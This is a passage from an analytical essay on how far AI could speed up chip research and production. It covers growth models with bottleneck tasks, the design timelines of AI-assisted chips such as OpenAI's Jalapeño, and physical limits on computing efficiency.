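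| The same, plus a quarter of human research tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90 percent of human research tasks | 225 times |

AI therefore speeds up research much more by being competent at most tasks than by being brilliant at a few. To make research ten times as fast, it has to take over at least about half of the tasks that people do now, however good it is at them. Machines also have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, but only ten times as productive if it takes over 80 percent.

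Jones expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. It could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because almost all the work is thinking, but it might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. Chip research probably falls in between, because engineers design circuits on computers but need physical tests to develop manufacturing processes.

The elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found values below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they relied on differences between the people on research teams, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether AI could make up for a shortage of equipment.

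The history of computing also supports this view. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks. According to a passage of his in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), an ordinary desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

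Chip research is a more direct test. Engineers designed new chips on computers that earlier chips had made much faster, yet progress stayed steady and needed ever more researchers. Better computers alone evidently didn't make the loop accelerate. But those computers could do only what someone had programmed them to, so people still had to do the rest of the work. AI can take over a growing share of that work, which is the change with the largest effect in Benjamin Jones's model.

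He adds that bottlenecks can occur at more than one level, because progress in one technology may be limited by slower progress in others. In AI hardware, a much faster processor does little to speed up the whole system if memory and the connections between chips don't keep up.

### Bottlenecks across the economy

The chip industry also needs power stations, machine tools and customers, so weak links elsewhere can slow it down. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some kinds of work and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. At the same elasticity, infinitely productive cognitive work, which they put at a third of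 the economy, would raise output by 50 percent. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, that gain falls to 18 percent.

They also estimate that if the United States had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines it already used, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines did in which years, a measurement they call heroic. If the estimate is roughly right, past growth came mostly from giving machines more kinds of work.

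In their simulations, automation keeps spreading and growth accelerates. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

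Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. But assumptions about the speed of automation matter at least as much, because weak links are equally strong in the faster and slower simulations. Even in the faster simulation, the share of tasks that people do initially shrinks by only about 4 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The blog's author expects earlier automation, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by then.

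### How fast human tasks have to disappear

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, whose growth model gives the 20 percent threshold for chip research, reply that explosive growth can survive bottlenecks if AI takes over human tasks fast enough. Each time AI labor grows relative to the number of people, the human tasks become a tighter limit. To prevent this from reducing AI's contribution to research, the ratio of human-only tasks to automated tasks has to fall at least in proportion to

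(AI labor per human)^(1−σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI labor per human requires the ratio to fall by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If people and AI each start with half of the tasks, the human share has to fall from 50 to 24 percent. Handing over tasks helps in two ways, since fewer weak links remain and people can concentrate on those that do.

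When the ratio falls at exactly this rate, AI's effective share of research stays the same, and the earlier condition for explosive growth still applies. The table shows how small the human share has to become if it starts at 50 percent.

| Rise in AI labor per human | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 0.8% | 3% | 11% |
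| 1 million times | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The first tenfold increase looks manageable at any of these values, but a millionfold increase is far harder. This is especially so because the last few tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. They might include repairing an unfamiliar machine or persuading a supplier to share its methods.

If 5 percent of tasks always need people, adding AI labor eventually stops helping. Research input can then grow only as fast as the human workforce, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth can't keep accelerating.

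Chip progress could still accelerate for a long time before human tasks limit it. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI labor is unlimited, people who concentrate on the 5 percent of tasks that still need them could do 400 times as much research as they could without AI. If only 1 percent of tasks need them, they could do 10,000 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.3, these limits fall to about 70 and 700 times. Permanent human tasks rule out endless acceleration, but they may leave room for an enormous amount of chip progress. These figures leave out equipment, which could limit progress much sooner.

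### A similar race in software

Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to AI software research and finds that it can accelerate by itself only if AI becomes both more efficient to run, so that the same chips supply more AI labor, and more capable, so that fewer tasks need people. Efficiency gains alone would add AI labor only to tasks that AI can already do, and with capability gains alone, the same amount of AI labor would have to cover more tasks.

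Each condition has its own returns to research, and both have to be above 1. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, barely above 1, and 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit that human tasks place on research about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough.

The capability estimate uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Better software accounts for a little under half of the increase in length. Software progress alone would then remove about 70 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4 percent in Jones and Tonetti's faster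 simulation. The first figure covers AI research and the second covers the whole economy, but the gap is wide enough to explain much of the difference between the forecasts.

Tadepalli also draws the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, to see how often the conditions hold.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
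| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the data are too noisy to treat these figures as probabilities of a software explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws.

Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed, but in the model, more chips would add AI labor in the same way as greater efficiency. Hardware growth could therefore help in the 37 percent of draws in which only efficiency falls short. It would help less directly where people's tasks are automated too slowly, although more chips also allow larger training runs, which have made AI more capable.

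However, the model leaves out experiments. The capability estimate also may not carry over to chip research, because task length is a much better guide to difficulty when all the work is done on a computer. A technician might need ten minutes to replace a faulty valve in a chipmaking machine, but an AI system without a robot can't do it at all.

### Growth through investment

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that formal research and development has produced only about 20 percent of American labor productivity growth since 1988, and additional capital about half.

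People who hold this view think a software explosion would probably run short of computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and they argue that a similar value in AI research would stop a software explosion before software improved even tenfold. AI could then speed up the supply of new chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that serve that chain.

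This objection applies to the idea that AI researchers could drive hardware progress while the rest of the economy stayed much as it was. It is much weaker against hardware feedback itself, since Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. Their research figures are also averages for the whole economy. Returns to chip research have been far higher, so automating it could matter much more than its small share of spending suggests.

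*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, also treats hardware feedback largely as a matter of investment. Spending on research drives hardware progress in the model according to

growth rate of hardware efficiency = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here, H is the computation that a dollar of hardware provides, θ sets the overall pace, and φ determines how much harder improvements become as H rises. With λ = 0.14, as mentioned earlier, ten times as much research spending makes hardware progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

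*GATE* includes several other factors that slow the gains from hardware. Hardware research improves only new chips, whereas better software makes every existing chip more useful at once. Expanding computing power quickly is disproportionately expensive because it strains the semiconductor supply chain. Chips also lose their value quickly, so some of the investment only replaces old ones.

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* gives growth rates of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year while automation spreads, despite bottlenecks in production. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily in the model than they had expected. According to Tadepalli, *GATE* uses an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, so its weak links are not much weaker than those in Benjamin Jones's examples.

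*GATE* predicts fast growth in large part because it assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and innovation. It therefore shows that slow hardware research and complementary tasks needn't prevent very fast growth if this assumption holds, but it can't show whether the assumption is true. Its standard version also assumes a single planner who foresees the future and invests for everyone's benefit. Optional settings add uncertainty and investors who ignore some of the wider benefits of research, and both tend to reduce investment.

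### Which inputs are hardest to replace

An input that only people can provide is a more lasting limit on chip progress than one that AI and robots can help produce. The second kind of input may still be scarce enough to hold up progress for years, but its supply can grow along with everything else.

Physical experiments are probably the tightest limit on chip technology at first. Equipment's share of spending, about a third for research in general and an assumed 40 percent for chips, shows how heavily research relies on physical resources. But the elasticity depends on how many test wafers a good simulation could replace, which these shares don't measure.

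Evidence on research jobs suggests that thinking alone won't be enough to automate research. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning could handle only 6 of 14 typical tasks of medical scientists, and only one of the five most important. They then used GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks in 12 research occupations and found that much of the work required physical presence or long, complex computer work. AI agents have since become much better at computer work, so the physical tasks are now the stronger part of this argument. Medical research is only a rough guide to chip research, though, because chip factories already automate much of their handling and measurement.

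Companies can build more test equipment, so a shortage of experiments doesn't fix the level of research. If thinking becomes abundant and equipment sets the pace, research eventually grows only as fast as the stock of equipment. With an r of 3 for chip research, the long-run results would be:

| Growth of research equipment per year | Improvement in chips per year |
|---|---|
| 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 73% |
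| 50% | 240% |

Faster growth in equipment would produce much faster chip progress, but progress would keep accelerating only if the growth rate of equipment kept rising. AI researchers can't keep that rate rising by thinking alone, though robots and automated factories might. The chip technology loop therefore depends more on the chip production loop than separate estimates of r suggest.

Know-how seems a less permanent obstacle, even though chip specialists pass on some of it in person. Once one AI system has learned to diagnose a faulty process, a company can copy it to every factory, but it has to train each new engineer separately. Getting the factory data to train such a system is difficult, because chipmakers have good reason to guard their methods. The growth models don't measure this limit separately, and the evidence for it comes more from descriptions of how the industry works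 than from estimates of its effect.

There is better evidence on capital, at least for the economy as a whole. Besides the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett cite for manufacturing, Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. At either value, abundant AI labor can't make up for missing factories. However, valuable work done by AI also brings in money to build them. American investment in capital is already about $5 trillion a year, five times private spending on research and development, so a lot of money could move toward chips if the returns were high enough. The cost of expanding quickly, which *GATE* includes, seems more likely to slow chip production than to stop it.

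Permission to build is the hardest of these inputs for AI to supply, and it has the least quantitative evidence. AI could prepare an application in minutes, but a government or a court would still decide when to approve it. The condition for explosive growth has no term for this, and Davidson and colleagues leave regulation out of their probability estimates. Unlike most human tasks, though, granting permission needn't take more work as the number of factories grows. If a government that takes two years to approve one factory wanted more chips badly enough, it could approve a hundred in a single decision.

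## How long the chip cycle takes and how far AI has shortened it

Getting permission is one of many delays between having an idea for a better chip and filling a data center with those chips. Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models, has the most detailed public timeline of any AI chip. AI did some of the design work. The timeline gives a rough idea of how much of the cycle AI can shorten by thinking faster, and how much depends on factories.

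### From an idea to working chips

Engineers begin with an architecture, a plan for what the chip will compute and how data will move through it. They describe the circuits in code, verify them with simulations and mathematical proofs, and turn the code into a physical layout. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes the chips on wafers, a packaging plant joins them to memory, and engineers get the first samples working, a step called bring-up. After more tests, the factory starts volume production and data centers install the chips.

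According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), OpenAI began work on its Jalapeño chip in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months after it started hiring the team. By late August 2026, engineers had spent three months on bring-up, so the first chips must have arrived around late May, six months after tape-out. Manufacturing typically takes three or four of those months, because a leading-edge wafer goes through many hundreds of steps in sequence. On the current schedule, most of Jalapeño's output will come at the end of 2027, two years after tape-out.

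OpenAI (2026) gives a shorter time, nine months from initial design to tape-out. Counting back from tape-out in November 2025 puts the start of design in about February 2025, so the nine months probably exclude hiring and early architecture work.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a team and choosing an architecture | 7 months for Jalapeño | People and thinking |
| Design and verification, up to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually 18 to 24 | Thinking and simulation |
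| Making and packaging the first chips | About 6 months | Factory work |
| Bring-up | 5 weeks to 3 months | Thinking and physical tests |
| Qualification and first installations | About 4 months for Jalapeño, as planned | Tests and assembly |
| Reaching volume production | About another year | Factory capacity |
| Building a factory, if existing ones are full | Usually 2 to 3 years | Construction |
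| Moving to a new manufacturing process | 2 to 3 years between generations | Research, new machines and construction |

The five-week figure for bring-up comes from Design & Reuse's *Using Synopsys Tools, Complex AI SoC Achieves Verification in 5 Weeks* (2025). The chip company Rebellions used Synopsys verification tools and gave a live demonstration five weeks after its first chips arrived. The last row refers to TSMC, which started volume production of its 5-nanometer process in 2020, its 3-nanometer process in late 2022 and its 2-nanometer process in late 2025. Research on each process began years earlier.

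Nvidia's Rubin chip is a check on the middle of the table. Shan and colleagues date its tape-out to October 2025, and the first systems were starting to ship to customers by August 2026, ten months later. The same step will take about 13 months for Jalapeño if OpenAI meets its target of first deployment by the end of 2026. An experienced company can evidently finish this step a few months sooner, but faster design would not remove the long wait in either timeline.

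### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

Designing a chip of this kind from scratch usually takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out, which is a better comparison for the 16 months that include hiring. Depending on which figures are compared, Jalapeño took between 40 percent and two-thirds of the usual time.

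AI probably accounts for only a modest part of that saving. OpenAI credits its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process", but it also credits close work between its software and hardware teams and Broadcom's expertise. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses circuits from one customer's chip to the next, and Shan and colleagues also cite heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. The AI available at the time was also far weaker than today's. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's technical account.

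The evidence is clearer for individual circuits. AI redesigned a multiplier so that it took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced the area of the logic in the chip's vector units by about 13 percent and in its matrix units by about 10 percent, and it confirmed the improvements during bring-up. (In August, Shan and colleagues had reported OpenAI's figure for the vector units as 8 percent.)

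If these units filled the whole chip and OpenAI used all the saved area for more of them, the chip could do 11 to 15 percent more computation. That equals four or five months of progress at the historical rate of one doubling every two years. The real gain is smaller, since the units share the chip with memory and wiring.

OpenAI has since applied newer models to chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports improvements of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area on important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor that engineers had already heavily optimized. OpenAI says the work made about a year's worth of design progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacturing. This is better evidence than Jalapeño that AI speeds up design, because the AI's changes are measured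 against an existing design. But the 14 percent figure is for the best block, and the speed-up of about 2.4 times applies to optimizing certain blocks, not to designing a whole processor.

AI also shortens some of the work that follows fabrication. Every new chip needs programs that use its circuits efficiently. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how the team used AI to get three open-weight models running well on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one model, the programs AI wrote ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's behavior to within 5 percent, according to Shan and colleagues. With it, AI can tune programs and test ideas for the next chip without waiting for fabrication.

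### How good the chip is

On the same three models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. It used a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Shan and his coauthors work. They watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests left out the long, many-step tasks typical of AI agents, and the comparison uses each chip's official power rating instead of the power it drew.

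Shan and his coauthors consider the comparison somewhat unfair to Nvidia because Jalapeño uses newer memory than the GB200 and will compete with Rubin. Compared with early results for Rubin, Jalapeño produced more output per watt but about the same output per dollar. Jalapeño's results should improve, since the tests didn't use a common technique in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. Part of its cost advantage comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's, which isn't a technical advance.

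Even so, Jalapeño is impressive for a first chip, since it roughly matches the market leader's newest one. Its direct effect on AI research is narrower than its efficiency suggests, because it can run more AI researchers but OpenAI did not design it to train better ones. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

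### Designs that take weeks

AI began working on chip layouts before it began writing circuits. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to arrange a chip's large blocks in hours. Google used it for several generations of its own AI chips, though other researchers disputed how well it compared with human experts and commercial software. Two of its creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of chip design so that AI and the chips it runs on can improve each other in a fast loop.

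AlphaChip handled one step of chip design, but the startup Architect Labs reports that in 2026 its AI system did almost all of the design work on Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and AI then wrote the circuits, tests, proofs and software in under two weeks. When the specification changed, the system could produce and check a new version within 48 hours.

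Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and doesn't yet exist as its own chip. Architect Labs says Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, but this compares a projection for Redwood on a Samsung manufacturing process with measurements of a real Jetson. Nvidia announced the Orin Nano in 2022, and a chip designed for one task should beat a more flexible chip at that task.

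Mistakes are also easier to fix on an FPGA. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), tests covered 95 percent of every block. If engineers find a bug in the remainder, they can load a corrected design the same day, but fixing it in a manufactured chip might require another production run. The two weeks also don't include the physical layout for a leading-edge process or the high-speed connections to memory and other chips that a data center chip needs. The result is strong evidence that AI can shorten circuit design and verification, but much weaker evidence that a chip like Jalapeño could reach tape-out within a month.

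In November, Architect Labs went further with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor whose architecture AI agents developed. *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) explains that the design builds on interaction nets, an existing way of writing a program as a graph. The processor runs the program by rewriting certain connected pairs of nodes, called active pairs. These pairs never overlap, so it can rewrite many at once. In a small search problem, the graph needs 3,183 rewrites, but the longest sequence that must run in order is only 262 steps, so about 12 rewrites are ready at a time on average.

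The agents took Frostbite to a final layout. Architect Labs reports that, across 25 programs, it achieves 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern, manufactured processor core. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, adds that Frostbite's results are pre-manufacture and that the baseline is an in-order core, which is simpler than those in most laptops and servers. On the 15 programs that the agents hadn't used for tuning, the advantage falls to 3.83 times, which implies about six times on the other ten. Some of the programs were also much smaller than usual, which may favor a design that keeps data in small memories close to the circuits.

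A gain of 3.83 times on unfamiliar programs would still be large if the manufactured chip achieved it. It would also be a different kind of contribution from a smaller multiplier, because it would come from a new architecture. The high returns that Bloom and colleagues found come from decades of shrinking transistors, and if shrinking slows, chip progress will depend more on new architectures. Frostbite suggests that AI can help find them, but it isn't an AI chip, and programs need a special compiler to run on it.

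Other groups report similarly short design times. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directing AI agents in evenings and weekends went from empty files to tape-out in five weeks. The chip contains a small neural network and went to a shuttle, a service that puts many people's designs on the same wafer to share the cost. *CHIA* (2026), which presents a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites a team at Verkor whose agent produced a design for an AI accelerator in 80 hours. AI let a few people do what used to need a team, but small designs like these leave out most of what makes a leading-edge chip slow and expensive to develop.

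In June 2026, Architect Labs expected its AI-generated designs to tape out on leading-edge processes later that year, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. Measurements of those chips would be a much better test than projections.

### What a one-month design would save

If AI cut design and verification from 18 months to one, and everything after tape-out took as long as it does for Jalapeño, the cycle would be 17 months shorter. How much that matters depends on which step counts as the end of the cycle.

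| End of the cycle | Time after tape-out | Whole cycle before | Whole cycle after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working chips | 6 months | 24 months | 7 months | 71% |
| First systems in a data center | 13 months | 31 months | 14 months | 55% |
| Volume production | 24 months | 42 months | 25 months | 40% |
| Volume production, if a three-year factory project starts at tape-out | 36 months | 54 months | 37 months | 31% |

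The third row is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because a few sample chips add almost nothing to the supply of AI labor. If each cycle doubled the quality of chips, ten years of 42-month cycles would make them about seven times as good, and ten years of 25-month cycles about 28 times. But the reduction from 42 to 25 months happens only once. With design down to a month, making AI designers infinitely fast would shorten the cycle by only another 4 percent, while halving the time after tape-out would shorten it by 48 percent.

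The last row assumes that the company waits for tape-out before it starts building the factory. If it starts the factory and the chip design together, the cycle before AI takes 42 months, because designing and ramping up the chip takes longer than construction. With a one-month design, the factory becomes the slowest part and the cycle takes 36 months, so cutting design by 17 months shortens the cycle by only six months.

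Some of the work after tape-out is also thinking, so it is too pessimistic to assume that nothing else changes. AI could shorten bring-up and prevent extra fabrication runs. By August 2026, OpenAI had a revised version of Jalapeño in production, with about 25 percent better performance per watt than the first, according to Shan and colleagues. If better simulation had produced the revised design the first time, OpenAI could have saved most of another fabrication cycle. That would be a saving of up to six months, about a third of the time saved by cutting design from 18 months to one.

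Very short design times could also change what companies build. A company that needs 18 months to design a chip has to guess which AI models people will run when it arrives, so it makes the chip more flexible in case it guesses wrong. *Redwood*'s abstract makes this argument for faster design. A company that could design a chip in one month would still have to guess two years ahead, because volume production would be that far off, but it could develop several specialized chips and manufacture only the most useful.

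### How long one trip around the loop has taken

The chip technology loop is measured from when AI works on a design to when AI runs on the resulting chips. GPT-4o worked on Jalapeño in early 2025, and the first systems were due by the end of 2026, so the loop takes almost two years, or nearly three counting to volume production.

In less than two years, OpenAI's models advanced from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI used in its latest work on chip design. The company is far along with a second generation of its Jalapeño chip and has started on a third. The second generation benefits from models that OpenAI trained on other companies' chips and improved with better algorithms. It can't have benefited much from AI running on the first generation, because so few of those chips exist.

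AI now contributes to chip technology, but its ability to do so has come mostly from the software loop and ordinary purchases of hardware. Better AI-designed chips have hardly begun to produce better AI. If software returns diminish, chip design would therefore lose much of its current source of improvement just when hardware feedback was supposed to take over. Existing AI could keep improving chips, perhaps for a long time, but the 2026 results don't show whether it could do so at an accelerating rate.

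*Redwood* reports a much faster cycle. Qwen, an openly available language model, ran on Redwood and helped design its next version. Architect Labs avoided the wait for fabrication by using an FPGA, a chip that can be reconfigured after it is made. But an FPGA still has to be manufactured, and it runs a design much less efficiently than a chip built for that design. The experiment connects the steps of the cycle but does not add to the world's computing power.

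### Factories and power

Production has grown quickly too, but so far AI has contributed mainly by increasing demand. By the end of March 2026, TSMC, which manufactures Jalapeño, expected to need 1.5 times as much new equipment as it had estimated in late 2025, and by July it expected to need 1.9 times as much, according to Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that the company is building new factories in Taiwan and the United States and upgrading old ones, but still can't meet all its customers' demand.

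These figures measure TSMC's needs rather than its suppliers' deliveries. TSMC's planned investment for 2026 has risen much less, from $52–56 billion in January toward $64 billion. The number of machines doesn't translate directly into cost, and TSMC may pay for some of them after 2026. Adding 1.9 times as much new equipment also doesn't mean making 1.9 times as many chips, since most of the company's output comes from machines it already has.

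Supply has trouble catching up because TSMC's estimate of its needs nearly doubled within about seven months, while a factory usually takes two to three years to build. A factory that TSMC started in July 2026 would begin production between mid-2028 and mid-2029 and would need more time to reach full output. TSMC can add machines to existing buildings sooner, as long as its suppliers can make them.

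This is the investment loop that 80,000 Hours describes, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips. People still design the factories, install the machines and build the power stations. Nothing in Jalapeño, Redwood or Frostbite automates that work, so the fully automated chip production loop that Forethought describes has barely started. The 2026 record shows that strong demand can make the industry expand quickly, but it gives little indication of how fast robots could build.

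Chips that reach a data center also need electricity. Shan and colleagues report that power currently limits OpenAI's computing more than money or floor space does, and that new grid connections often take longer than the hardware or the building. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines and generators on site, as xAI has done at its Colossus 2 data center.

Better chips can partly make up for slow construction in this case. If Jalapeño keeps its measured advantage in everyday use, a data center that replaced its GB200 or GB300 chips with Jalapeño could do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work on the same power. OpenAI would not need a new power station for that increase, but it could replace the chips only as fast as TSMC made new ones.

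## How many orders of magnitude hardware could add

Jalapeño's measured advantage of 1.5 to 1.9 times per watt is 0.2 to 0.3 of an order of magnitude (OOM). Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates much larger potential gains of about 6 OOMs from better chips, 5 from more chips on Earth, and 9 more if industry captures all the sun's energy. Software could add about 12. Forethought calls these estimates rough, and they leave out regulation and other human constraints.

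If hardware had only 1 or 2 OOMs left, it could not sustain an intelligence explosion for long, however high its returns to research. Forethought measures both kinds of hardware progress through energy:

computation per second = watts × operations per joule

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second. Better chips do more operations per joule, and more chips use more watts.

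### Better chips of today's kind

About 2 of the 6 OOMs for chip technology are available without a new kind of chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient conventional chips could become. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of them.) In their model, an operation uses energy in two ways:

energy per operation = switching transistors + charging wires

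They estimate that a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers. Each switch also charges at least one wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Drawing values at random from plausible ranges gives a central result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

AI chips often use longer numbers, which need more circuitry. Ho and his coauthors assume that energy rises with the square of a number's length, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performed 1.4 × 10¹², which left room for a 207-fold improvement, or 2.3 OOMs.

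Ho and colleagues estimate that there is room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. Much depends on how small transistors can get. An industry roadmap expects the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, while the most optimistic case in Ho and colleagues' model allows 2.5 nanometers.

Nvidia's Rubin chip provides a newer baseline than the H100, which is now four years old. Nvidia publishes Rubin's speed at several precisions, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives its power draw as roughly 1.8 kilowatts.

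| Length of numbers | Rubin, operations per joule | Limit for conventional chips | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 times (2.1 OOMs) |
| 8 bits | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 times (2.1 OOMs) |
| 4 bits | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 times (2.4 OOMs) |

So four years of progress have hardly changed the estimate of 2 OOMs, partly because 16-bit energy efficiency has improved so little. According to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has historically doubled every two years. At that pace, Rubin would be about four times as efficient as the H100, but at 16 bits it is only 1.6 times as efficient.

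Nvidia has gained more by making chips faster at low-precision arithmetic. Its Rubin chip does almost nine times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. That is a real gain for AI if models work as well with 4-bit numbers, but few bits are left to remove.

### Near the Landauer limit

The other 4 OOMs would require different hardware. The Landauer limit is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, and it equals

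k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The ceiling is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought takes today's chips to do 10¹³, which leaves 6.5 OOMs.

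Rubin performs almost exactly 10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule, so this estimate also holds after the update. A whole data center is slightly less efficient because it also powers other equipment. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. That works out to 7 × 10¹² operations per joule, which raises the room for improvement to 6.6 orders of magnitude.

But conventional chips can't get near the Landauer limit. The table breaks down the gap, using the middle of each range from Ho and colleagues and assuming a 4-bit operation must erase about 5 bits.

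| Why conventional chips use more energy | Extra energy |
|---|---|
| Switches need a safety margin to be reliable | 50 times |
| Circuits switch more transistors than the minimum | 60 times |
| Wires need charging | 4 times |
| All three combined | 12,000 times (4.1 OOMs) |

The safety margin may be the hardest to remove. Ho and his coauthors think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. If that is unavoidable, even perfect circuits without wires would leave 4.5 to 5.5 OOMs of room above today's chips instead of 6.5.

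The number of erasures per operation matters as much. In a forum discussion of *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a commenter notes that a games console uses enough energy for about 10 billion erasures per operation. One could explain this gap by assuming that each operation requires a million erasures, though the commenter finds that number excessive. If each operation did require that many, the 8-bit ceiling would be only about 30 times Rubin's efficiency.

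The commenter's doubt seems justified. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, and chips typically switch about a tenth of their transistors at a time. That implies about 15,000 switches per operation on an ordinary chip, so a million can't be the minimum.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing could go beyond the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to undo each step, so it doesn't have to erase anything. It also has to recover the energy it puts into its transistors and wires, which ordinary chips turn into heat. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their estimate because they would require substantial changes to how chips work.

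Reversible circuits waste less energy when they charge and discharge slowly. As a rough rule, running them at a tenth of the speed cuts the loss per operation to a tenth, but doing the same amount of computation in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits. This is not worthwhile while chips cost much more than the electricity they use, but it could become so if automated factories made chips very cheap and energy became the main constraint.

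The 2-OOM estimate also leaves out several technologies that aren't reversible, including optical connections, analog circuits and memory that does its own calculations. Any of them might recover some of the 4 OOMs between the two ceilings, but their limits are less well worked out than the limit for conventional chips.

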